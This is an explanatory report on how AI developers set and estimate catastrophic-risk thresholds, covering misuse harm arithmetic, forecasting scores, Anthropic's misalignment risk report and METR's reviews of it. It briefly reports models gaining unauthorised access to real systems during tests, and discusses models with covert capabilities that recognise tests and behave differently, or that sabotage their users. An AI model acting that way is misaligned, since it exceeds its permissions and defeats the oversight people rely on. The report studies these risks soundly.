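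AI developers had made little progress on any of this by the time of SaferAI's review in December 2025. A lack of methods for analysing AI risk may be part of the reason. Combining the companies' best practices would give a score of 75% on risk governance but only 39% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can adopt governance practices from other industries, while ways of analysing AI risk may still have to be developed.

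### Three companies' thresholds as one number

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried to translate the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind into common minimum standards, or "floors", that an outsider could audit. Their translation works best for AI that speeds up AI research.

The companies word this threshold differently. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, observed or expected, that is plausibly due in large part to automation. OpenAI's is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained "for several months". Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no figure.

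To compare them, Anterola and colleagues calculate how much extra progress each threshold implies:

- **Anthropic:** a year at double speed produces two years of normal progress, which is 12 months more than usual.
- **OpenAI:** if "several months" means three, then three months at five times normal speed produces 15 months of normal progress, which is also 12 months more than usual.
- **Google DeepMind:** the wording is loose enough to fit either.

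They choose OpenAI's version as the floor because it takes more advanced AI to reach, so every company should be able to accept it as a minimum. That version is AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The trend comes from a fixed period in the past, because a trend that kept rising with each new model could hide an acceleration. Their test case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It scored 161, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, from 122 to 138 points over 357 days, was 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore 2.66 times faster than the trend, well short of five. These figures are approximate because the scores come from a document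 in which Anthropic used its own selection of tests.

Besides the scores, an auditor would need to know when each model first became available inside the company, because a company could stay below the floor by delaying a release. The auditor would also need to know whether the company had sharply increased its computing power, which could explain a jump without any help from AI. Scores on AI research tasks would help show whether AI had contributed. The tests would have to use comparable software and computing budgets, because both can affect the result.

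This makes the floor fairly easy to check, but the translation loses some of what Anthropic promised. The two thresholds imply the same extra progress at one point, but they are not equivalent everywhere. If automation let a company keep up 2.66 times the trend for a full year, it would cross Anthropic's threshold without ever reaching this floor. The floor also leaves out the word "expected", which makes Anthropic's wording cover a doubling that the company foresees but has not yet seen. A formula based on past scores cannot capture that. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their floor is backward-looking and regard this as a reason for every company to accept it.

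### Estimating the harm from misuse

For misuse, the same researchers calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks attempted each year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the average harm of a success. They do this for each type of attack with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. They also apply a multiplier for how widely the developer releases the model, which is highest for a model that anyone can download and modify and close to zero for one used only inside the company.

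The structure comes from a method that SaferAI published in 2025. Analysts choose scenarios, break each attack into stages, and estimate how often the attack succeeds without AI. They pick tests that indicate a model's relevant ability and ask experts how much a model with a given test result would improve an attacker's chances at each stage. Finally, they combine the estimates in a simulation that carries their uncertainty through to the final estimate. The method uses language models as simulated experts alongside human ones. In a related study of cyberattacks, a human panel checked the estimates for only one of nine scenarios.

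Anterola and colleagues start their own calculation for cyberattacks from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Using largely their own assumptions for the rest, they find that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a figure they take from California's definition of a catastrophic risk, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access gives them.

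An auditor could check whether the 1.5% target is met. They would need to find out how often identity checks let the wrong people through, how often misuse escapes monitoring, and how well the model resists jailbreaks. They would also need evidence about stolen accounts, purchases through front companies, and the security of the model's weights. The researchers do not claim that any existing safeguards meet the target.

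The $67.9 billion figure deserves little trust, and its authors present it only as an illustration. Almost three-quarters of it comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes. They calculate that a model that could not complete a single simulated break-in to a company network would still add $49.9 billion. The total depends mostly on how much they assume AI helps with simple crimes, not on the advanced ability that the companies' thresholds address. The calculation also leaves out any help AI gives defenders, and it compares a yearly sum of many small losses with a legal definition that concerns a single incident.

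The proposed floor for cyberattacks is based on a test rather than the dollar figure. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. No model had done this before 2026. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview later did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having reached its "High" threshold, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

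Anterola and colleagues offer no number for biological weapons. Incident data can correct errors in their estimates for cyberattacks. But sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened in modern times, so nobody can check an expert's guess about how often people would try, how often they would succeed or how many would die. No accepted test covers the whole path from idea to attack, either. Numerical estimates are therefore weakest for one of the worst harms developers worry about.

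### A worked risk allowance

Suppose society accepts one AI-assisted catastrophe every 10,000 years on average, and five developers share this limit equally. Each developer's limit is then one catastrophe every 50,000 years on average, or 0.00002 a year.

Now suppose that people make 20 serious attempts a year to misuse one developer's model. Its safeguards fail in 2% of attempts. When they fail, there is a 1% chance that the model's help turns an attempt that would have failed into a successful one. The expected rate is:

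20 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.004 catastrophes a year

That is one catastrophe in 250 years, or 200 times the developer's allowance. If all five developers were in the same position, the world could expect one every 50 years. The developer could get back within its allowance in several ways:

| What changes | Attempts a year | Chance that safeguards fail | Chance that the model then makes the attempt succeed | Expected catastrophes a year |
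|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 2% | 1% | 0.004 |
| Only the safeguards | 20 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.00002 |
| Only the model's usefulness to attackers | 20 | 2% | 0.005% | 0.00002 |
| Only the number of attempts | 0.1 | 2% | 1% | 0.00002 |
| Safeguards and usefulness together | 20 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.00002 |

If a developer relied on safeguards alone, they could fail only once in 10,000 attempts. Testers would need to make about 30,000 independent and realistic attempts, with none getting through, to be about 95% confident that the failure rate was that low. Combining measures demands less of each one. In the last row, the safeguards have to become 20 times better and the model 10 times less useful to an attacker, perhaps because the developer removes dangerous knowledge from it or because society gets better at stopping attacks.

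The equal split is also debatable. If a sixth developer enters the market, each share falls to one in 60,000 years, and the other five have to improve their protections even though their models have not changed. Regulators could give larger shares to companies with more users, but that would reward size. The calculation also assigns each attempt to one developer, but an attacker blocked by one company can try the next, so the industry's total risk may depend largely on whichever company has the weakest safeguards.

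### Absolute and marginal risk

The example counted only attempts that would otherwise have failed, so the figure depends on what the attacker would have used instead. Compared with a world without AI, the model might make the difference in 1% of cases. If the attacker could have used an equally good model from a rival developer, the figure would be close to zero, even though the attacker is just as dangerous.

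A developer setting a safety target has to state whether the target limits absolute risk, meaning the total, or only the marginal risk that one model adds. The argument for marginal risk is that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, while its users lose the benefits. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, because a developer should not have to answer for all cybercrime. They would still state the increase as an amount, not a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

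Marginal risk can stay small for every developer while the total grows. If existing models create a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and each new release adds a tenth to the current risk, the total will be almost seven times as high after 20 releases. Yet every developer can truthfully report that its model made only a small difference. If five companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can point to the other four and claim to have added almost nothing.

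The problem gets worse if a developer also counts the models it expects its rivals to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company might then act recklessly partly because it assumed the others would. Several companies already measure risk relative to competitors, according to Stelling and colleagues, who think this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

A fixed baseline would largely prevent this. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares it with a world without generative AI. Neither baseline changes when a rival releases a new model, so small increases in risk add up and eventually count. The disadvantage is that a company may have to restrict a model even though the same help is freely available elsewhere. A developer could publish the increase in risk over both a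 fixed baseline and the tools currently available, and explain which figure its decision relied on. Readers would then know whether the developer considered the model safe or only thought that withholding it would be pointless.

### Arguments for and against numbers

Numbers let people compare different dangers. Without a common unit, a company might spend heavily on a small biological risk and neglect a larger risk from cyberattacks. Koessler and colleagues concede that the company could discover this by estimating both risks, without setting a limit. But they think that setting a limit in advance also stops a company from deciding that a risk is acceptable once it already wants to release the model.

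The pressure may then shift to the estimate, because a company that has promised to keep its risk below 1 in 50,000 has an incentive to estimate it at 1 in 60,000. Regulators could check the figures, or require companies to ask different experts about different stages of an attack so that no single person controls the result. These measures would help, but they wouldn't resolve how well anyone can estimate the inputs.

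Numbers can also help decide when more safety would cost too much. The nuclear advisory committee proposed spending up to $1 million to prevent each delayed cancer death and $5 million for each early death. Many industries set one limit that nobody may exceed and, below it, a range in which companies must keep reducing risk until the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. For AI, measuring the benefits is the difficult part. Maritime regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit should outweigh a death, and measured benefit by company revenue. But an AI developer's revenue may reflect very little of what society gains from a scientific discovery made with its model.

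Writing a limit as a number also lets developers share it, as the five developers did in the example, which they could not do with a phrase like "acceptable risk". But someone still has to decide how to divide the limit, and no organization currently has that job.

Critics can fairly object that a figure such as 1 in 50,000 looks like a measurement when it is mostly guesswork. For example, the July 2026 paper estimates the chance of completing one kind of network attack in two ways, gets 60% and 8.4%, and describes the discrepancy as an unresolved problem. Publishing a range is more honest than publishing a single figure, but a limit still has to specify which point in the range counts. The NRC used the average. If half of the experts think that a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and half think 1 in a million, the average is about 1 in 2,000, which is determined almost entirely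 by the pessimists' estimate. Avoiding numbers would not remove this disagreement, because both groups could agree that the risk is "low" while their estimates differed a thousandfold.

People also disagree about how much risk is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British rules on transporting dangerous substances accept a chance of one in a million a year, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels accept only one in 100 billion. Deaths are also only one of the harms that might count. The nuclear committee discussed the loss of farmland and water supplies in 1980 but did not propose a limit for them. The reply to these objections is that companies already make these choices whenever they release a model, and publishing a number lets others criticize them.

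A company that picks its own number is deciding how much danger to impose on people who never agreed to it. The nuclear advisory committee regarded setting safety criteria as a mainly social and political task. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, possibly after public consultation, but they encourage companies to start experimenting now. The EU's code of practice already calls for risk acceptance criteria from developers. A company could publish its number as a proposal, as the committee did in 1980. The committee expected its figures to be only a first step, and the NRC took another six years to adopt a final policy.

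## How far can a developer's own risk estimates be trusted?

A limit such as one catastrophe in 50,000 years helps only if someone can estimate how close a developer comes to it. At present, the developer usually makes that estimate, and it also has a product to sell. People trust weather forecasters partly because they can compare the forecast with the next day's weather. They can check some of AI developers' estimates in the same way, but not estimates of the worst harms.

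### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if about 10% of the events they rate at 10% happen, about 70% of those they rate at 70%, and so on. A single forecast can't show whether someone is calibrated. If a developer gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the developer may have been wrong or just unlucky. If a calibrated forecaster made 100 such forecasts, usually between 4 and 16 of the events would happen, so 30 would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low.

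A forecaster can be calibrated but not very useful. Suppose 30% of a company's safety projects finish late. A manager who gives every project a 30% chance of being late is perfectly calibrated, but can't tell anyone which projects are more likely to be late.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards forecasters for being calibrated and for telling likely events from unlikely ones. Each forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, and each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

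Here are two imaginary forecasters at an AI company:

| Event | Did it happen? | A's forecast | A's squared error | B's forecast | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers find a serious jailbreak by March | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| The next model completes a simulated network attack | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 60% | 0.16 |
| A security project finishes on time | No | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
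| A safeguard fails for more than a week | No | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.23** | | **0.19** |

A came closer on three of the four events but has the worse score because of one confident mistake. Such a heavy penalty for confident mistakes is useful in safety work, where a developer who is confidently wrong about a safeguard may do more damage than one who admits to being unsure. Four forecasts are far too few to tell which forecaster is better.

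### The chance of harm and the chance of finishing on time

A developer can give a safety goal two different probabilities. It might say that it has an 80% chance of finishing a security project by July, and that the chance of someone stealing a model and using it to cause a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 a year.

Outsiders can score the first kind of estimate within a year or two. Anthropic's five open Roadmap goals are due between 15 December 2026 and 1 July 2027. If the company published its estimated chance of meeting each one now, anyone could calculate its Brier score after the last deadline. Five forecasts wouldn't show much about calibration, but several years of forecasts from several companies would make a decent record.

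A phrase such as "moderate confidence" couldn't be scored consistently, because one reader might take it to mean 55% and another 80%. If the company then missed the goal, its squared error would be 0.30 on the first reading and 0.64 on the second. Scoring also requires a clear outcome, which the alignment goal that Anthropic "retired" in October did not have.

Accurate predictions about meeting deadlines are also limited evidence that a company can estimate danger well. If a company met 80% of the goals it had given an 80% chance of meeting, that would show that its managers understand their own organisation, but not that they understand how likely their models are to cause a disaster.

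### What years without a catastrophe can prove

No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind these frameworks address, but a short calculation shows that this record is only weak evidence of safety.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is *p* in each year that one AI system is in use, and that the years are independent. The chance of *n* years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this equal to 5%:

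(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on the risk per trial is about 3/*n*.

Ruling out a risk of 1% a year therefore takes about 300 event-free system-years. Five developers with three event-free years each have 15 system-years between them, which is only enough to rule out risks above about 18% a year. Showing that the risk is within the allowance of one catastrophe in 50,000 years would take about 150,000 event-free system-years.

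Even these bounds are too optimistic. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a hidden flaw in one company's models may well exist in another's, and their years without an incident aren't independent evidence. The systems also keep changing, so an incident-free year with 2024 models is weak evidence about models that can do far more.

A scoring rule can't make a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk trustworthy. If one expert puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, the first gives ten years without a catastrophe a probability of about 90%, and the second about 99%. Ten such years would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1, although the two estimates differ tenfold. A severe enough catastrophe would also leave no survivors to score the estimates.

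### Forecasts that events can correct

A developer can still earn trust for the parts of its estimate that can be checked against results. In the worked example of a risk allowance, the developer could forecast how many misuse attempts it will detect next quarter and how often outside testers will get past its filters. Readers could then compare those forecasts with the results to judge how much to trust the two numbers. The chance that the model's help makes an attempt succeed would remain mostly a guess.

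Four kinds of forecast look practical, with invented probabilities here:

- **Evaluation results:** "Our next model will complete the 32-step simulated attack in at least 8 of 10 attempts: 70%"
- **Incidents:** "One of our models will enter an outside computer system without permission in the next six months: 15%"
- **Safeguard failures:** "We will discover that a filter was off for more than a month: 10%"
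- **Dates of capability:** "A model will meet our automated-research threshold before 1 July 2027: 60%"

Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company had not noticed the gap when it assessed the risk in February 2026, and it downgraded that assessment in August. If in February it had published a forecast of how likely it was to be wrong about its own safeguards, readers could now judge whether it had been overconfident.

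Its search for security incidents is another example. In July, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and reported three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. The first search therefore caught three of the four known cases, which gives a rough measure of how far to trust a similar search that finds nothing. Few companies have published anything like this.

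Forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record, and the well-known errors are mostly underestimates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record on other questions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

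A more recent case is the forecasting of how much AI speeds up its own development. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team did not expect a substantial one. In November METR estimated that test scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to METR's report as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Greenblatt's whole range is below that interval, though test scores may not measure exactly the speed-up he had in mind.

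A developer that underestimates AI progress will finish its safety protections too late. But people tend to remember the forecasts that failed spectacularly, so a few examples can't establish how accurate AI forecasters are. Measuring their accuracy requires a complete list of forecasts, including those that came true and those that predicted breakthroughs that didn't happen.

Impressions from inside a company cannot replace such a list. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, while progress on test scores had only about doubled. Both figures could be accurate, since faster work on single tasks may not speed up everything else. But someone who had only the employees' answers could badly overestimate the overall effect.

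### How Anthropic reaches its verdict on misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is one of the most detailed attempts by a developer to estimate a catastrophic risk. Its chapter on misalignment begins by splitting the risk into three parts: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (appearing across a wide range of situations), and unknown misalignment that is context-dependent (appearing only in situations that testing might miss). For each part, Anthropic considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and what share of that harm its protections would fail to prevent. Multiplying the three gives the risk from that part, and adding the parts gives the total.

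This is the same arithmetic that engineers use for reactors, but Anthropic uses words instead of numbers. It claims that expected harm from known misalignment is "low", that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that protections are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if such misalignment does exist. None of the eight main claims contains a number.

Without numbers, it is hard to check how the grades combine. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, and grades each of them more weakly than the conclusion:

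- Experience with earlier models makes severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely".
- Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment make it "somewhat unlikely".
- The way the company trained these particular models makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- The company's tests of the models' behaviour make it "unlikely".

Weak evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if it is independent. For example, a developer might start with a 50% estimate of a risk and have four independent lines of evidence against it. If two of them would each lower the estimate to 20% on their own ("unlikely") and the other two would each lower it to 35% ("somewhat unlikely"), all four together would lower it to about 2%, which most people would call very unlikely.

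But the four lines probably share an assumption. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they could not easily misbehave without leaving signs. As Zvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company acknowledges that many other claims would fail if this one were false. If the assumption had a 20% chance of being false, and its failure raised the chance of misalignment from 2% to 20%, the overall chance would be about 6%. These figures are invented, but they show that a rating of "very unlikely" could depend heavily on a link between the claims that verbal grades can't express.

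Anthropic is open about where it could be wrong. It lists four limitations:

- Its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- Models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and behave differently in them.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

Each of these would make the true risk higher than the estimate, so a fair range around Anthropic's central figure would extend much further above it than below it.

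The company did make some allowance for this. By Zvi's account, its combined claims implied a "very low" risk, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating. Raising an estimate to account for uncertainty is correct in principle. Suppose an argument, if sound, implies a risk of 1 in 100,000, but has a 1% chance of being unsound, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 9,000, almost all of it from the chance that the argument is unsound.

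### Probability words

A reader can't tell whether the step from "very low" to "low" meant that the estimated risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. Anthropic itself has mixed up the two grades. The summary of the system card for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models gave the alignment risk as "low", while a later section gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

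Words for probability have long caused misunderstandings in intelligence work. In 1951 US analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked colleagues who had agreed to the wording what chance they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Readers can still misinterpret probability words when a report publishes definitions of them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%. David Budescu and colleagues showed sentences from IPCC reports to people in 24 countries and found that readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the word.

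AI developers could easily copy this, but they would need a finer scale than the IPCC's. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, yet a one in 200 chance of catastrophe requires completely different decisions from a one in 20 million chance. A usable scale would need a separate grade for each factor of ten, and developers would need to state whether a grade refers to the likelihood of harm alone or to likelihood and severity together.

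Comparing grades over time also requires the thresholds to stay the same. Anthropic changed the wording of two of its capability thresholds between its February and August reports. Zvi finds that the new threshold for novel biological weapons is narrower, because it considers only whether a model can stand in for scarce human experts. A company may have good reasons for such a change, but it could grade its models against both the old and new wording for one report, so that readers can see how much of any difference comes from the new wording.

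### What METR found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025, when it examined a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the organisations using them. That report called the risk "very low but not negligible" (quoted in METR, 2025). In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but wanted more analysis in places.

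METR was more critical of the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The risk may still have been very low, but readers couldn't learn that from Anthropic's argument.

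METR's review of the August chapter on misalignment followed on 20 October. In a heading, Zvi summarises METR's verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. These positions are compatible, because reviewers may doubt that a chain of verbal grades proves anything and still think, from what they know about the models, that a catastrophe is improbable. In that case, their agreement supports Anthropic's conclusion but not its method, which matters because Anthropic may want to reuse the method on more dangerous models.

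The October review is also a fairly light check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who read only the developer's own account may miss the same things the developer missed. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say the process changed none of their conclusions.

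METR's November study of automated research shows how much an assessment can change with better evidence. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff over about eleven weeks, and concluded that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions make its work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

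### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Some critics think that developers avoid numbers because honest ones would be alarming. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue this in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which examines five frameworks, four from early 2025 and one from December 2023. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about advanced AI for many years, but the views in the series are the authors' own and not those of the institute as a whole.

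They argue that a developer should estimate the total risk it creates, and stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. The developer would have to estimate how likely it is to overlook a dangerous ability altogether, fail to detect one it is looking for, or lack adequate protection, and then how much risk remains. They found that none of the five frameworks provided for estimating any probabilities.

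Collman and colleagues are especially worried about dangers that nobody has listed. They note that the oil industry distinguishes "known" risks, which managers have formally documented, from "unknown" ones, and investigates near misses to turn unknown risks into known ones. AI frameworks mostly cover dangers that developers can already describe. For example, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its March 2025 policy because it didn't yet understand that ability well enough. In the same policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations carried substantial risk, but such a case is hard to make for a poorly understood danger.

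Zvi makes a similar objection to the August report, which analyses eight pathways to catastrophe. He argues that showing these eight are unlikely doesn't show that other pathways are, because the company chose its protections with the same eight in mind. Testing that reasoning would require checking how well the protections work against dangers their designers had never considered.

The critics test the frameworks' wording by inserting the words they think are missing. Where Google DeepMind describes models that pose risks of severe harm, they add "we assess to" before "pose". These small additions are effective because they remind the reader that a test can miss an ability the model has.

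Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism. The August report lists ways the company could be wrong, and its final rating allows for uncertainty. But it still doesn't give a numerical estimate of the total risk, which Collman and colleagues would want even if it were a guess. They point out that NASA publishes estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure, along with the level of risk at which it would stop.

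The critics ask for "well-calibrated" estimates that cover unknown pathways as well as known ones. A developer could produce such estimates, but given the rule of three, nobody could show that they were well calibrated, because the catastrophes in question have never happened. The critics also lack a track record for their own forecast that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds artificial superintelligence.

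A developer can probably answer both sides best by giving a range and explaining it. It might write that it estimates the risk at 1 in 10,000 a year, that it could defend any figure from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 500, and that most of the spread comes from doubt about whether its tests detect hidden abilities. Readers could then see how much the developer doesn't know more clearly than if it had called the risk "low", and researchers could see which uncertainty to work on first.

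### Conflicts of interest and the fear of lawsuits

Collman and colleagues suspect that developers leave out these numbers because an honest total might frighten investors and persuade governments to intervene. They offer no direct evidence of that motive, and developers may instead doubt that their numbers would be reliable. But the incentive is real, and the Space Shuttle programme shows how far it can push estimates apart within one organisation. After the Challenger accident in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it nearer 1 in 100,000. Over the whole programme, NASA lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights.

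Anthropic raised its misalignment rating, disclosed the gap in its filters and downgraded its earlier verdict, so its record doesn't look like simple concealment. Zvi had doubted that Risk Reports would be worth much, but he was grateful that the company revealed information it didn't have to, some of it alarming. However, METR found that the public report understated how fast AI research was speeding up, one of the most important facts in the report.

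Using several independent estimators would reduce the conflict of interest. Each would write down an estimate before seeing the others, the company would publish all of them, and nobody's pay would depend on the answer. Averaging four estimates halves the typical error if the errors are independent. If all four people rely on the same company report, however, their errors will be correlated, and with a correlation of 0.5 the average would reduce the error by only about a fifth. Adding estimators with different evidence and different assumptions therefore helps more than adding ones who read the same document. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude that raises objections, but Claude can hardly count as an independent judge of whether Claude models are trustworthy.

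Published track records would help readers decide whose risk estimates to believe. Each estimator, including the developer, would forecast test results, incidents and safeguard failures. An outside body could keep the records so that nobody could quietly remove forecasts that turned out wrong. A good record wouldn't prove that someone's estimates of catastrophic risk are right, but a poor one would be a strong reason to doubt them.

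Lawyers worry that if a company writes that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster, and a disaster follows, victims can quote the figure in court as proof that the company knew of the risk. There is some evidence to support this worry. In experiments that the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors showed a carmaker no leniency for having weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save.

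Vague wording gives less legal protection than it seems to. A court can ask what "low but not negligible" meant, and can often obtain internal estimates the company chose not to publish. A company that published its range, had outsiders challenge it and acted on the result could at least show that it took the danger seriously. But this defence helps only after someone has sued. Until then, a company that publishes numbers is an easier target than a rival that calls its risk "low".

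## Which outside risks should a developer name, and how?

Legal considerations sometimes favour disclosure. A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must tell investors what could go wrong. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, whose AI arm competes with Anthropic, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them.

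Many of the risks in those 93 pages are external, meaning events or conditions outside the developer's control that could make a safety goal fail. A goal that depends on such factors can still be a good one, but readers need to know about the dependence to judge how ambitious the goal is and whom to blame if it fails.

Developers have more control over some outcomes than others. Anthropic's policy goal for July 2026 was to develop and share proposals for managing AI risks across the industry, which it could do alone. On 10 June it published a framework that would let the US government block dangerous models and would require independent evaluation (The Indian Express, *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*). Anthropic can't decide whether Congress passes such a law, but it can try to influence the decision. In July it gave a second $20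 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards (Anthropic, 2026).

A developer should list a contractor's mistakes as an outside risk only if the developer could not reasonably have prevented or noticed them. For example, contractors typed the exchanges that Anthropic failed to filter for bioweapons content, but Anthropic was responsible for checking the filters, so that failure was internal.

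### How outside events defeat a goal

A developer's safety goal can fail because of what its rivals do. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns investors that other companies may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that its own approach can't fully reduce. Even if Anthropic finished every item on its Roadmap, someone could still cause a catastrophe with another company's model.

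Rivals can also lead a developer to weaken its own protections. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that American companies have made their models much more cautious about dangerous questions. She asks whether they will rethink that caution as they face Chinese open models that, in the AP's paraphrase carried by Boston 25 News, "likely will tell you whatever you want". Her question is about what companies might do and isn't evidence that any have weakened their protections. A developer could watch for this pressure by tracking how many customers it loses over refused requests.

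Theft works differently, because it defeats a protection the developer has already built. A filter on Anthropic's servers is useless against someone who runs a stolen copy of the model elsewhere. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic's prospectus names states, state-sponsored groups and the company's own insiders as possible intruders, and says that people might apply for jobs under false identities to get at its secrets. Anthropic also cites an episode from September 2025, when it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool against about 30 targets and succeeding in a few cases. Because the group misused the model without stealing it, the episode shows that state hackers want this kind of help but doesn't show that they can take the weights.

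Governments can harm a safety goal by acting or by doing nothing. Zvi reports that Amodei lists Anthropic's clash with the US Department of War among the choices that show the company's principles, and agrees that those choices were costly. A developer in such a dispute may have to choose between keeping a restriction on its models and keeping an important customer. Inaction matters most for goals that need a law. President Trump has called the AI companies' recent warnings "a hoax", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*, so any goal that assumes strict federal rules soon is doubtful.

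Investors put financial pressure on a safety goal. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic has told investors its public-benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Such delays are expensive because Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is running, which it expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That payment is more than the company's average monthly revenue of $2.7 billion in the first half of the year.

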